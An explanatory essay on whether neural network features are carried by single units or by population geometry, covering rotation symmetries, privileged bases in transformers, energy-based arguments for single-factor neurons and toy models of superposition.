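# Whether neural network features live in individual units or in population geometry

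## What it means for a feature to live in a unit or in a population

A neural network is a large set of simple units that pass signals to one another. In a brain, the units are neurons and the signals are electrical impulses. In an artificial network, the units are numbers that a computer calculates from other numbers. Both kinds of network represent things, in the sense that some part of their activity differs when an animal sees a face rather than a tree, or when a language model processes a plural noun rather than a singular one. Researchers have disagreed for decades about where in the activity to find these representations. One view is that single units have their own meanings, which a scientist can discover by recording one unit for long enough. The other is that meaning belongs to the pattern across the whole population, and a single unit is about as informative as a single pixel of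 a photograph.

The choice between these views determines which research methods make sense. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the units are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals nothing that studying random mixtures of neurons would not. If the units do matter, a method that measures only distances between activity patterns misses part of the representation.

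### Vectors, axes and rotations

If a layer of a network has n units, its response to one input is a list of n numbers, one per unit. This list is the activity vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each number is a coordinate of a point in a space with n axes. These axes, each corresponding to one unit, form the native basis. In the notation of Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, unit i corresponds to the vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in the i-th place and 0 everywhere else.

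A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. With weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), the activity along that direction is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and can use, such as redness, or the fact that a noun is plural. The term is hard to define precisely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and only tentatively favours one. It adopts the hypothesis that features correspond to directions. If two features are present with strengths s₁ and s₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activity vector is s₁W₁ + s₂W₂, and further features add further terms. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand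 for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty, and the arithmetic doesn't refer to any particular coordinate.

A feature lives in a unit when its direction matches one of the native axes exactly or nearly. It lives in the population when its direction has sizeable weights on many units. De Varda and colleagues note that a feature could also fall between these cases, occupying several units but not the rest.

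Rotating the axes means multiplying every activity vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, which satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Each unit's new response is a weighted sum of the old responses. Lengths, distances and angles do not change, because (Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y. The distances and angles among a population's responses to different inputs make up its representational geometry. A rotation therefore generally changes what a recording from one unit would show, but preserves the geometry. If only the geometry matters, a rotation should not change anything of interest.

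### Two units turned by 45 degrees

Take a layer with two units. Unit 1 carries redness, a, and unit 2 carries roundness, b, so that x = (a, b). A very red, slightly round object produces the vector (3, 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, using the matrix Q whose rows are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. The new activity vector is

Qx = ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2),

which for this object is about (1.41, 2.83). Unit 1 now goes up with redness and down with roundness. Unit 2 goes up with both, and an experimenter who recorded from it would report a neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

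A linear readout is a later stage that takes a weighted sum of the units. Before the rotation, the weights (1, 0) return the redness. Afterwards, the weights (0.71, 0.71) return it, since 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 3, and the weights (−0.71, 0.71) return the roundness, 1. This works for every input and any number of units, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. It works equally well on noisy recordings, because the noise is rotated with the signal. The rotation also preserves distances. An object that is round but not red, (0, 1), lies 3 away from the first object, and its rotated version, (−0.71, 0.71), lies 3 away from the rotated first object.

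If everything between two layers is linear, the second layer can completely undo a rotation of the first layer's output. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) show this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* for a network of two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Inserting a rotation Q after the first matrix and its inverse before the second gives f(x) = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x, which is the same function. The two versions of the network give the same output for every input, even though one may have a clean unit for every feature and the other may have none.

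The axes matter once an operation treats each unit separately. The ReLU, a common operation in artificial networks, does this by replacing negative numbers with zero. It leaves the round, non-red object (0, 1) unchanged, but it turns the rotated version (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). The readout weights that worked before the ReLU now give a redness of 0.5 and a roundness of 0.5 instead of the correct 0 and 1.

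### Four claims about single units

"Single units matter" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

The native axes may be privileged, meaning that they carry more meaning or function than randomly rotated axes would, even if only slightly more. Usage of the term varies somewhat. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the network's architecture, such as a ReLU, sets the native axes apart, though they add that features often fail to line up with such a basis. De Varda and colleagues instead measure privilege by rotating the axes at random and checking whether single axes then match some target less well.

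The axes may also be convergent, meaning that axes with similar response profiles appear in independently trained networks or in different brains. Researchers can test for this without knowing what the axes mean. Axes can be privileged without being convergent, as Brown and colleagues found in networks that classify images. When they rotated a layer at random and retrained the later layers, accuracy did not recover, so the particular axes mattered. Yet networks that started from different random weights did not develop the same axes.

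A unit is selective if it has one meaning. Researchers call an artificial unit polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the most famous case, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists say a biological neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several task variables at once.

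A weakness of the notion of selectivity is that whether a unit counts as selective depends on the observer's list of features. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network that multiplies two numbers. A natural way to do this is to use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some units responding to the sum and others to the difference. These units look polysemantic to an experimenter who varies x and y one at a time, but clean to someone who thinks in sums and differences. A reader's comment on the essay makes the same point with a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. It would look like a jumble to an observer who had never studied thermodynamics, because it would go up both when the gas warms and when two gases mix.

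Finally, a unit may be causal, meaning that later stages use its output and altering it changes the network's behaviour. A unit could respond reliably to punctuation even if the rest of the network made no use of its output. The standard test is ablation, in which an experimenter switches the unit off and observes how the network's behaviour changes. Studying a unit's downstream effects can also overturn a conclusion about its meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that becomes active in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The passages are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John".

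De Varda and colleagues argue that polysemantic units do not imply arbitrary axes, because a unit can code for several things and still be more selective for them than a random mixture of all the units would be. The 45-degree example illustrates this when it is repeated across a layer of 100 units, made of fifty such pairs and carrying 100 independent features of equal variance. Every unit is polysemantic, since it carries two features, and its correlation with each is 0.71, ignoring signs. Rotating all 100 axes at random turns each unit into a blend of all 100 features, with a typical weight of 0.1 on each. Even the best match for a given feature among the 100 new units will then usually have a correlation of only about 0.27. The native axes therefore match the features much better than random axes do, although none of them has a single meaning. They are still not the best axes available,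 since turning each pair back by 45 degrees would bring every correlation to 1.

That layer has exactly as many features as units, so polysemantic units alone do not prove superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that when features are merely misaligned with the units, some rotation will put each feature on its own axis. No rotation can do this in superposition, because there are more features than axes.

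### From Barlow and Hebb to distributed representations

Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist who had earlier found neurons in the frog that respond to particular visual stimuli, gave the single-unit view its boldest statement in 1972. He set out five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. According to the first, describing what a single nerve cell does, how it influences other cells and how it responds to them is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. According to the fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. Barlow did not claim that each thing perceived has its own cell. The vision scientist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but objected that the first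 dogma leaves out any theory of what the cells compute.

The main rival idea is older, dating from 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a group of neurons that perceptual learning has connected into closed loops. The historical review *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* explains that these loops can keep themselves active for a time after the stimulus has gone, which allowed assemblies to serve as the basis of thought in his theory. Neuroscientists now use the term for something briefer. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* describes assemblies as sets of neurons that fire together within a few dozen milliseconds at most.

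A version of this debate began in research on artificial networks in the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. They argue that distributed representations generalise without an added mechanism. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections of all the units in the chimpanzee pattern change. Because the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own unit, learning about chimpanzees would not affect what the network infers about gorillas.

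In 2018 the neuroscientist Eichenbaum asked, in *Barlow versus Hebb*, whether it was time to abandon feature detectors and adopt the cell assembly as the unit of cognition. The argument for doing so was that neurons in many brain areas show mixed selectivity and change their tuning from one situation to another.

The old dispute over single units and populations is not quite the same as the question of whether rotating the axes matters. Hebb's cell assembly is a set of particular cells, so a random rotation of the axes would scramble its membership. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues describe each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of the item, so the chimpanzee is spread over many units while each unit still means something. One can therefore reject Barlow's view and still think the native axes are special. Neither Hebb's theory nor the 1986 chapter depends on the much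 stronger claim that any rotation of the axes would work equally well.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence from machine learning concerns transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out a standard way of describing them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

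Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from one token's residual stream to another's through a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP layer handles each token separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and most other interpretability researchers use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit in one of these MLP layers. The neuron's input weights pick out a direction in the residual stream, and a non-linear function turns the result into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Part 2).

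A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, according to the 2021 paper, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and all of them pass information to later layers through it. This crowding is one reason many researchers stopped looking at units directly and turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

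Each dimension of the residual stream is also a unit, but unlike an MLP neuron, it has no non-linear function applied to it individually. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices that can take any values, as in the two-matrix network above. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues concluded that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, and that its coordinates should therefore have no special significance. Anthropic's later *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

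## Theory: which parts of a network fix their own axes

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that rearranges its internal activity but leaves its output the same for every input. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these symmetries set a minimum standard for claims about representations. If a measurement changes under a symmetry, it describes one way of writing the weights rather than a property of the model. Different parts of a network have different symmetries, so whether an axis could be arbitrary depends on where in the network it is.

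### Linear layers and elementwise non-linearities

The two-matrix network f(x) = W₂W₁x, whose second matrix can undo any rotation of the hidden layer, is the most permissive case. Any other invertible matrix A cancels out as well, since f(x) = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x. One could therefore stretch or shear the hidden layer as well as turn it, which makes even the distances and angles between activity vectors arbitrary. Training often narrows the choice. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, generally changes when one stretches the layer but not when one rotates it. Penalties of any other form would break the rotational symmetry too, according to Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*

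An elementwise non-linearity, which applies the same function to each unit separately, removes nearly all of this freedom. With the 45-degree rotation Q from the redness and roundness example and the input x = (1, 2), rotating after the ReLU gives Q·ReLU(x) = (−0.71, 2.12), while rotating before it gives ReLU(Qx) = (0, 2.12).

The damage can be permanent. An ordinary ReLU keeps the inputs (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) distinct because it leaves both unchanged. The rotation turns them into (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71), and the ReLU then turns both into (0, 0.71). No later layer can distinguish an object with roundness 1 and no redness from one with roundness 0.5 and redness 0.5.

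Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes survive several common non-linearities. An invertible matrix A is harmless before the ReLU if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x. A few well-chosen inputs show how restrictive this is:

- If x is −1 on unit k and 0 elsewhere, ReLU(x) is zero, so ReLU(Ax) must be zero as well. Column k of A therefore has no negative entries.
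- If x is 1 on unit j and 0 elsewhere, the ReLU changes nothing on either side, so column j of B equals column j of A.
- If x is 1 on unit j and −t on unit k, with t > 0, ReLU(x) is the same as in the previous case. Every row i must then satisfy ReLU(Aᵢⱼ − tAᵢₖ) = Aᵢⱼ for every t. If Aᵢⱼ is positive, Aᵢₖ has to be zero.

Therefore, no row of A can have two non-zero entries. Since A is invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and column, so it only reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, Godfrey and colleagues find that A can only reorder the units. They also prove that the ReLU's symmetries single out the native axes and no other finite set of directions, and they speculate that this could justify studying single units.

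The hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP layers come right after a non-linearity of this kind. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, points out that the next weight matrix can undo a rotation of these neurons' outputs, but that the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation itself. Rotating the neurons therefore requires an extra step in the model's computation.

The axes of a ReLU layer therefore matter to the function, whether or not each of them carries a single feature.

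### The residual stream

The residual stream has no elementwise non-linearity, but a normalisation step rescales the input to each attention or MLP layer. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions, divides the input vector h by its length, up to a constant. A rotation Q does not change the length of h, so normalising Qh gives Q·n(h), where n(h) is the normalised h.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this fact to prove that one can rotate the whole stream for free. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream, including the embedding, with QW_out. Replace every matrix W_in that reads from it, including the final one that produces the token scores, with W_inQᵀ. The stream now starts as Qh instead of h, and the normalisation turns it into Q·n(h). The first layer then receives

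W_inQᵀQ·n(h) = W_in·n(h),

which is exactly what it received before. Its neurons and attention heads behave as they did, and it adds Q times its old output to the stream. The stream is again Q times its old value, so the same argument applies to the next layer and all the way up to the token scores. Ashkboos and colleagues call this property computational invariance. The non-linearities inside the layers do not interfere, because each W_inQᵀ undoes the rotation before they apply.

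The argument needs a rotation because a general invertible matrix would change the vector's length. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same reasoning to show a limit on reconstructing a model from its outputs. Two models whose streams differ by a rotation give identical outputs, so no number of queries can distinguish them. The rotation must also be the same at every depth, because each layer adds its output to the same stream as earlier layers. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) obtains a separate rotation for each layer only by inserting a rotation matrix into the skip connection around the layer.

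In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and these gains do not commute with a rotation. They are linear, though, so one can fold them into the next matrix before rotating, which gives W_in·diag(α)·Qᵀ for gains α.

The other common version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. This distinguishes the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, h = (3, 1) has an average of 2. Subtracting it gives (1, −1), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0). Rotating first gives (1.41, 2.83), and subtracting the new average of 2.12 gives (−0.71, 0.71), a different vector with a different length. With LayerNorm, the free rotations are those that leave the all-equal direction unchanged. In a stream of d dimensions, they form the rotation group of a space with d − 1 dimensions.

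Subtracting the mean hardly helps single out the native axes. The all-equal direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it favours no particular unit, and some of the rotations still allowed mix all the units thoroughly. Rewriting the network also removes the restriction. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the gains into those that read from it. This leaves RMSNorm without gains and doesn't change the outputs, so every rotation is allowed again. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion.

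Engineers already use this freedom on trained models. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its axes line up with the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the axes with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on tasks for which it was given no examples. In trained models, a few coordinates of the stream take much larger values than the rest, which makes it hard to store activations with only four bits per number. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomised rotation to spread these outliers over all the coordinates without changing the output.

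The outliers show that trained coordinates can be unusual even where the function does not require it. A later section discusses the Adam optimiser as a possible cause. The invariance is exact only when the arithmetic is sufficiently precise, because rounding acts on each coordinate separately.

Some directions in the stream have a fixed role, but they aren't the native axes. The final matrix assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, and these directions rotate with the stream. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, treats them as a privileged set in an otherwise arbitrary space and measures other activity against them. In 12-layer models, the outputs of attention layers, decoded into token scores, lay between 75 and 96 degrees from the model's final scores at every depth. Rotating the stream would not change these angles.

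### Attention heads

An attention head computes a query vector q = W_Q·h for the token that receives information and a key vector k = W_K·h′ for each token that could supply it. The dot product q·k gives each supplying token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, W_V·h′, multiplies it by a matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream.

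Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot product. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λ⁻¹)ᵀW_K therefore leaves every attention score unchanged for any invertible matrix Λ, since (Λq)·((Λ⁻¹)ᵀk) = q·k. The residual stream allows a smaller set of transformations than this, and the larger set includes ones that change angles. For example, if Λ multiplies the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the keys are scaled inversely, the perpendicular queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.9998. Yao and colleagues conclude that the angle between two queries, as researchers usually compute it, is not a property of the model, though angles in the residual stream may be.

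Values and outputs have similar freedom. Replacing W_V with ΛW_V and W_O with W_OΛ⁻¹ leaves a head's output unchanged, because the head only averages the value vectors and the softmax never acts on their coordinates. Mixing values across heads generally does change the output, since each head averages with its own weights. The boundaries between heads are therefore fixed, but the axes within each head's value space are arbitrary. *GaugeQuant* notes that when several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, they must also share the same rotation.

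Most of the query and key freedom disappears in models with rotary position encoding. This method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If Rₙ is the resulting rotation at position n, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

(Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk,

so it depends on how far apart the tokens are. A matrix Λ now leaves the scores alone only if it commutes with all these rotations. Because the speeds differ, Λ cannot mix different pairs, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. For a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers, two for each of the 32 pairs, where a general Λ has 4,096. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that these changes, the free choice of Λ for the values and the reordering of heads together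 make up the full symmetry of attention with this encoding.

Rotary encoding thus fixes planes rather than axes. Each query or key unit belongs to a definite pair, but one can still rotate the two units of a pair into each other. Yao and colleagues point out that angles also remain unreliable, because one can stretch some pairs more than others.

### Hard tasks and matching axes

These symmetries determine which axes could be special, but not whether training gives those axes similar roles in different networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions it must. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to resemble each other.

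The theorems connect two kinds of alignment between networks, both defined on activity just before the non-linearity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a rescaling. Since a rotation is a linear map, weak alignment does not seem to require individual units to match.

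The first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers is much more demanding. A ReLU unit has a bend at zero, so the next layer's activity, plotted against this layer's, bends wherever one of the units crosses zero. The linear maps between the two networks cannot create or remove a bend, so both networks must bend at the same inputs, which requires their units to match. In the example with redness a and roundness b, a network whose units carry a and b bends along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, while a network with units at 45 degrees bends along a = b and a = −b. A linear map relates the two networks before the ReLU, but none can relate them at the next layer if that layer uses the bends.

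This argument covers only units that the task uses. A ReLU unit is used if the task's inputs push it to both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture can solve the task to a given accuracy. In a layer with d units, at least a fraction m/d must then have counterparts in the other network. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600, that fraction is at least 60%. An approximate version of the theorem allows small errors in the weak alignment if the weights stay within fixed bounds.

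A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared, rather than at every layer. If every earlier layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit is redundant, then strong alignment spreads backwards through all of them, except for a set of weights with zero volume. In the approximate version, the permitted error is multiplied by a constant at each step back, so the guarantee can become weak in a deep network. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these constants for real architectures.

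It is unclear how far the theorems apply to trained networks. Nobody has measured m for a large model. Yamins and Nayebi infer that m/d is often moderate or high from the continued improvement of larger language models, but this evidence is indirect at best. They also acknowledge that training does not choose weights uniformly and might favour the exceptional cases, although they see no reason why it should. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, image classifiers with different starting weights did not arrive at the same axes, which suggests that ordinary networks can be far from the ideal case.

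The first theorem does not cover the residual stream because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates individually. Computational invariance provides a counterexample. A transformer and a copy with a rotated residual stream compute the same function, and a linear map relates their streams perfectly at every depth, but their axes need not match. Yamins and Nayebi accordingly find that weak alignment can spread backwards along the stream, while strong alignment holds for MLP neurons and, up to the symmetries inside each head, for attention heads. They argue that researchers who failed to find matching units in the residual stream of vision transformers were looking in the wrong place.

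### Non-negative firing and energy costs

Two networks could have matching units that are all hard to interpret. A separate line of theory in neuroscience tries to explain why a unit should carry only one variable. It starts from the facts that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

Suppose redness and roundness vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries only redness needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. Its energy, measured as mean squared activity, is the variance plus the squared baseline, or 1/3 + 1. Two such neurons, one for each variable, use 2.67 in total. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves each neuron's variance at 1/3, but its signal can now fall to −1.41 when both variables are at their extremes. Each neuron then needs a baseline of 1.41, and the pair uses 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67. The rotated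 code therefore uses 75% more energy, even though its geometry is the same.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove the general result. Let neuron j respond to factor k with weight Mⱼₖ, and let the factors be independent, with variance σ² and a range from −a to a. For a fixed total variance C across the population, the lowest possible energy with given weights is

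(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term does not depend on how the code divides the factors among neurons, and the second is zero only if no neuron responds to more than one factor. Both constraints are necessary for this argument. Without non-negativity, no baseline would be needed, and the energy constraint alone would not distinguish one set of axes from another, because a rotation preserves the length of every activity vector. In simulations with small linear networks, mixed units returned when any one of the constraints imposed by Whittington and colleagues was removed.

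The proof also assumes that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors. The published paper did not state this assumption for its second theorem, which concerns networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. In a later correction, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with neurons in opposed pairs, one active when a signal u is positive and the other when it is negative. Such a pair needs no baseline. When u and a second signal v are the 45-degree mixtures of the two factors, every neuron is mixed, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear code. The pairs' energy use is the average of u² + v², which no rotation changes, so pairs for the unmixed factors would use the same amount. For this kind of code, minimizing energy therefore does not favor one set of axes over another. The corrected theorems do not cover non-linear networks. In simulations of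 those networks, the same constraints did produce single-factor units, though mainly in later layers when the inputs were non-linear.

Features don't have to be independent to get separate neurons. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outcome depends mostly on which extreme values occur together. If redness and roundness still range from −1 to 1 but can never both be extreme, their possible combinations form a diamond, |a| + |b| ≤ 1, instead of a square. Separate neurons still need baselines of 1. A code that mixes the two features by rotating the diamond 45 degrees turns it into a square that extends only 0.71 in each direction. The mixed code now takes less energy, because the sum of the squared baselines falls from 2 to 1.

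For a linear code that has to reproduce its inputs, Dorrell and colleagues derive an exact condition. Write s for the variables with their means subtracted, oriented so that each one's minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Every neuron in the cheapest code carries at most one variable if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more variables,

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²,

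where the angle brackets denote an average over the data, and otherwise some neurons mix. The first term is the squared baseline of a mixed neuron, the second corrects for correlations, and the right-hand side is the total of the squared baselines of separate neurons. Because the minimum depends on extreme cases, removing a single data point can change the best code from separate to mixed. In non-linear networks, which the proof does not cover, removing the corners of the data's range also produced much more mixing than adding comparable correlations that left the corners in place.

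The theory may explain why grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, shifted their firing pattern towards rewarded places in one experiment but not in another. Whittington and colleagues point out that the animals in the first experiment ran along stereotyped paths between rewards, so location and reward did not vary freely. On this account, a neuron's mixed selectivity may reflect the combinations of variables that an animal encounters, as well as the computation that the neuron supports.

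These arguments don't determine which neuron encodes which variable, since reordering the units carries no penalty in the models. The assignment is less arbitrary in brains. Whittington and Dorrell note that long connections take up space and energy, which favours placing similarly tuned neurons close together, and that genetically distinct cell types have different roles from the start. They also concede that their broader thesis, that a few such constraints largely explain which algorithms the brain uses, is far from established.

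## Theory: storing more features than there are units

The energy argument gives each feature its own neuron, which is possible only if there are at least as many neurons as features. A language model may not have that many. Elhage and colleagues point out that models store information about people with only modest public profiles, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. If every such person needed a separate dimension, a layer with a few thousand units would not have enough. Their 2022 paper uses very small networks to study when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and how the features' directions are then arranged.

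### The toy model

The network compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The higher S is, the sparser the features. Training minimises

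L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Because Elhage and colleagues generate the data themselves, they know what the true features are, which nobody does for a trained language model.

Without the ReLU, such a network never gains by storing more than m features, because the interference among overlapping directions outweighs the benefit of the extra features. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden units, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When the features were dense, the network stored the five most important in orthogonal directions and left out the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it began storing more of them in overlapping directions, and the most important features were the last to share dimensions. The overlapping features at first formed antipodal pairs, in which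 two features point in exactly opposite directions, and later formed other shapes.

The smallest antipodal pair stores two features in one hidden unit, with h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, so ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover them except when both are active and cancel. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and active with probability p. A network that stores only the first feature has an error of p, because it misses the second whenever it occurs. The antipodal pair gets both features wrong when they occur together, so its error is 2p². At p = 0.01, this is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. The ReLU is necessary because a linear readout of h cannot explain more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

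To measure sharing in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/2. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the trained values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

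### Five features in two dimensions

Take five directions of length 1 in a plane, at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Each feature's direction has a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, reading out all five features gives

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, but the outputs for the two neighbours are still 0.31. A negative bias can remove these errors. If every direction has length ℓ and every feature has bias b, the readout is ℓ² + b for feature 1 and 0.31ℓ² + b for each neighbour. Setting these to 1 and 0 gives ℓ² = 1.45 and b = −0.45, which makes the output exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

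This makes weak features come out too small. A feature with a value of 0.5 now comes out as 1.45 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as zero. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained had only a slight negative bias, with directions a little longer than 1 to compensate.

Two active features cause errors that the ReLU cannot always remove. If neighbours are active together, each reads 1.31 instead of 1 without a bias, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes for the same pentagon. Features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, do worse. With both at 1 and no bias, the readout before the ReLU is

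(0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5),

so feature 2, which is absent, reads more than three times as high as the two features that are present. With the bias and length calculated above, feature 2 is the only one with a positive output.

Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 2.3% have two or more. At 1%, these figures fall to 4.8% and 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of the five features was active relative to the rest. The other features moved away from it when it was more frequent and toward it when it was rarer. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

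None of these calculations refers to the two hidden units. If a rotation Q replaces W with QW, the output becomes

ReLU((QW)ᵀQWx + b) = ReLU(WᵀQᵀQWx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

which is what it was before. The loss is therefore the same for every orientation of the pentagon. Its two units are always mixed, since an axis can be perpendicular to at most one of the five directions, but training has no reason to prefer one mixture to another. Elhage and colleagues had to rotate their solutions into line before they could compare them. Superposition by itself does not say where the axes fall.

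### A ReLU on the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues then applied a ReLU to the hidden units as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The pentagon no longer works in this model. In the orientation above, feature 4 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and the hidden ReLU would set both to zero.

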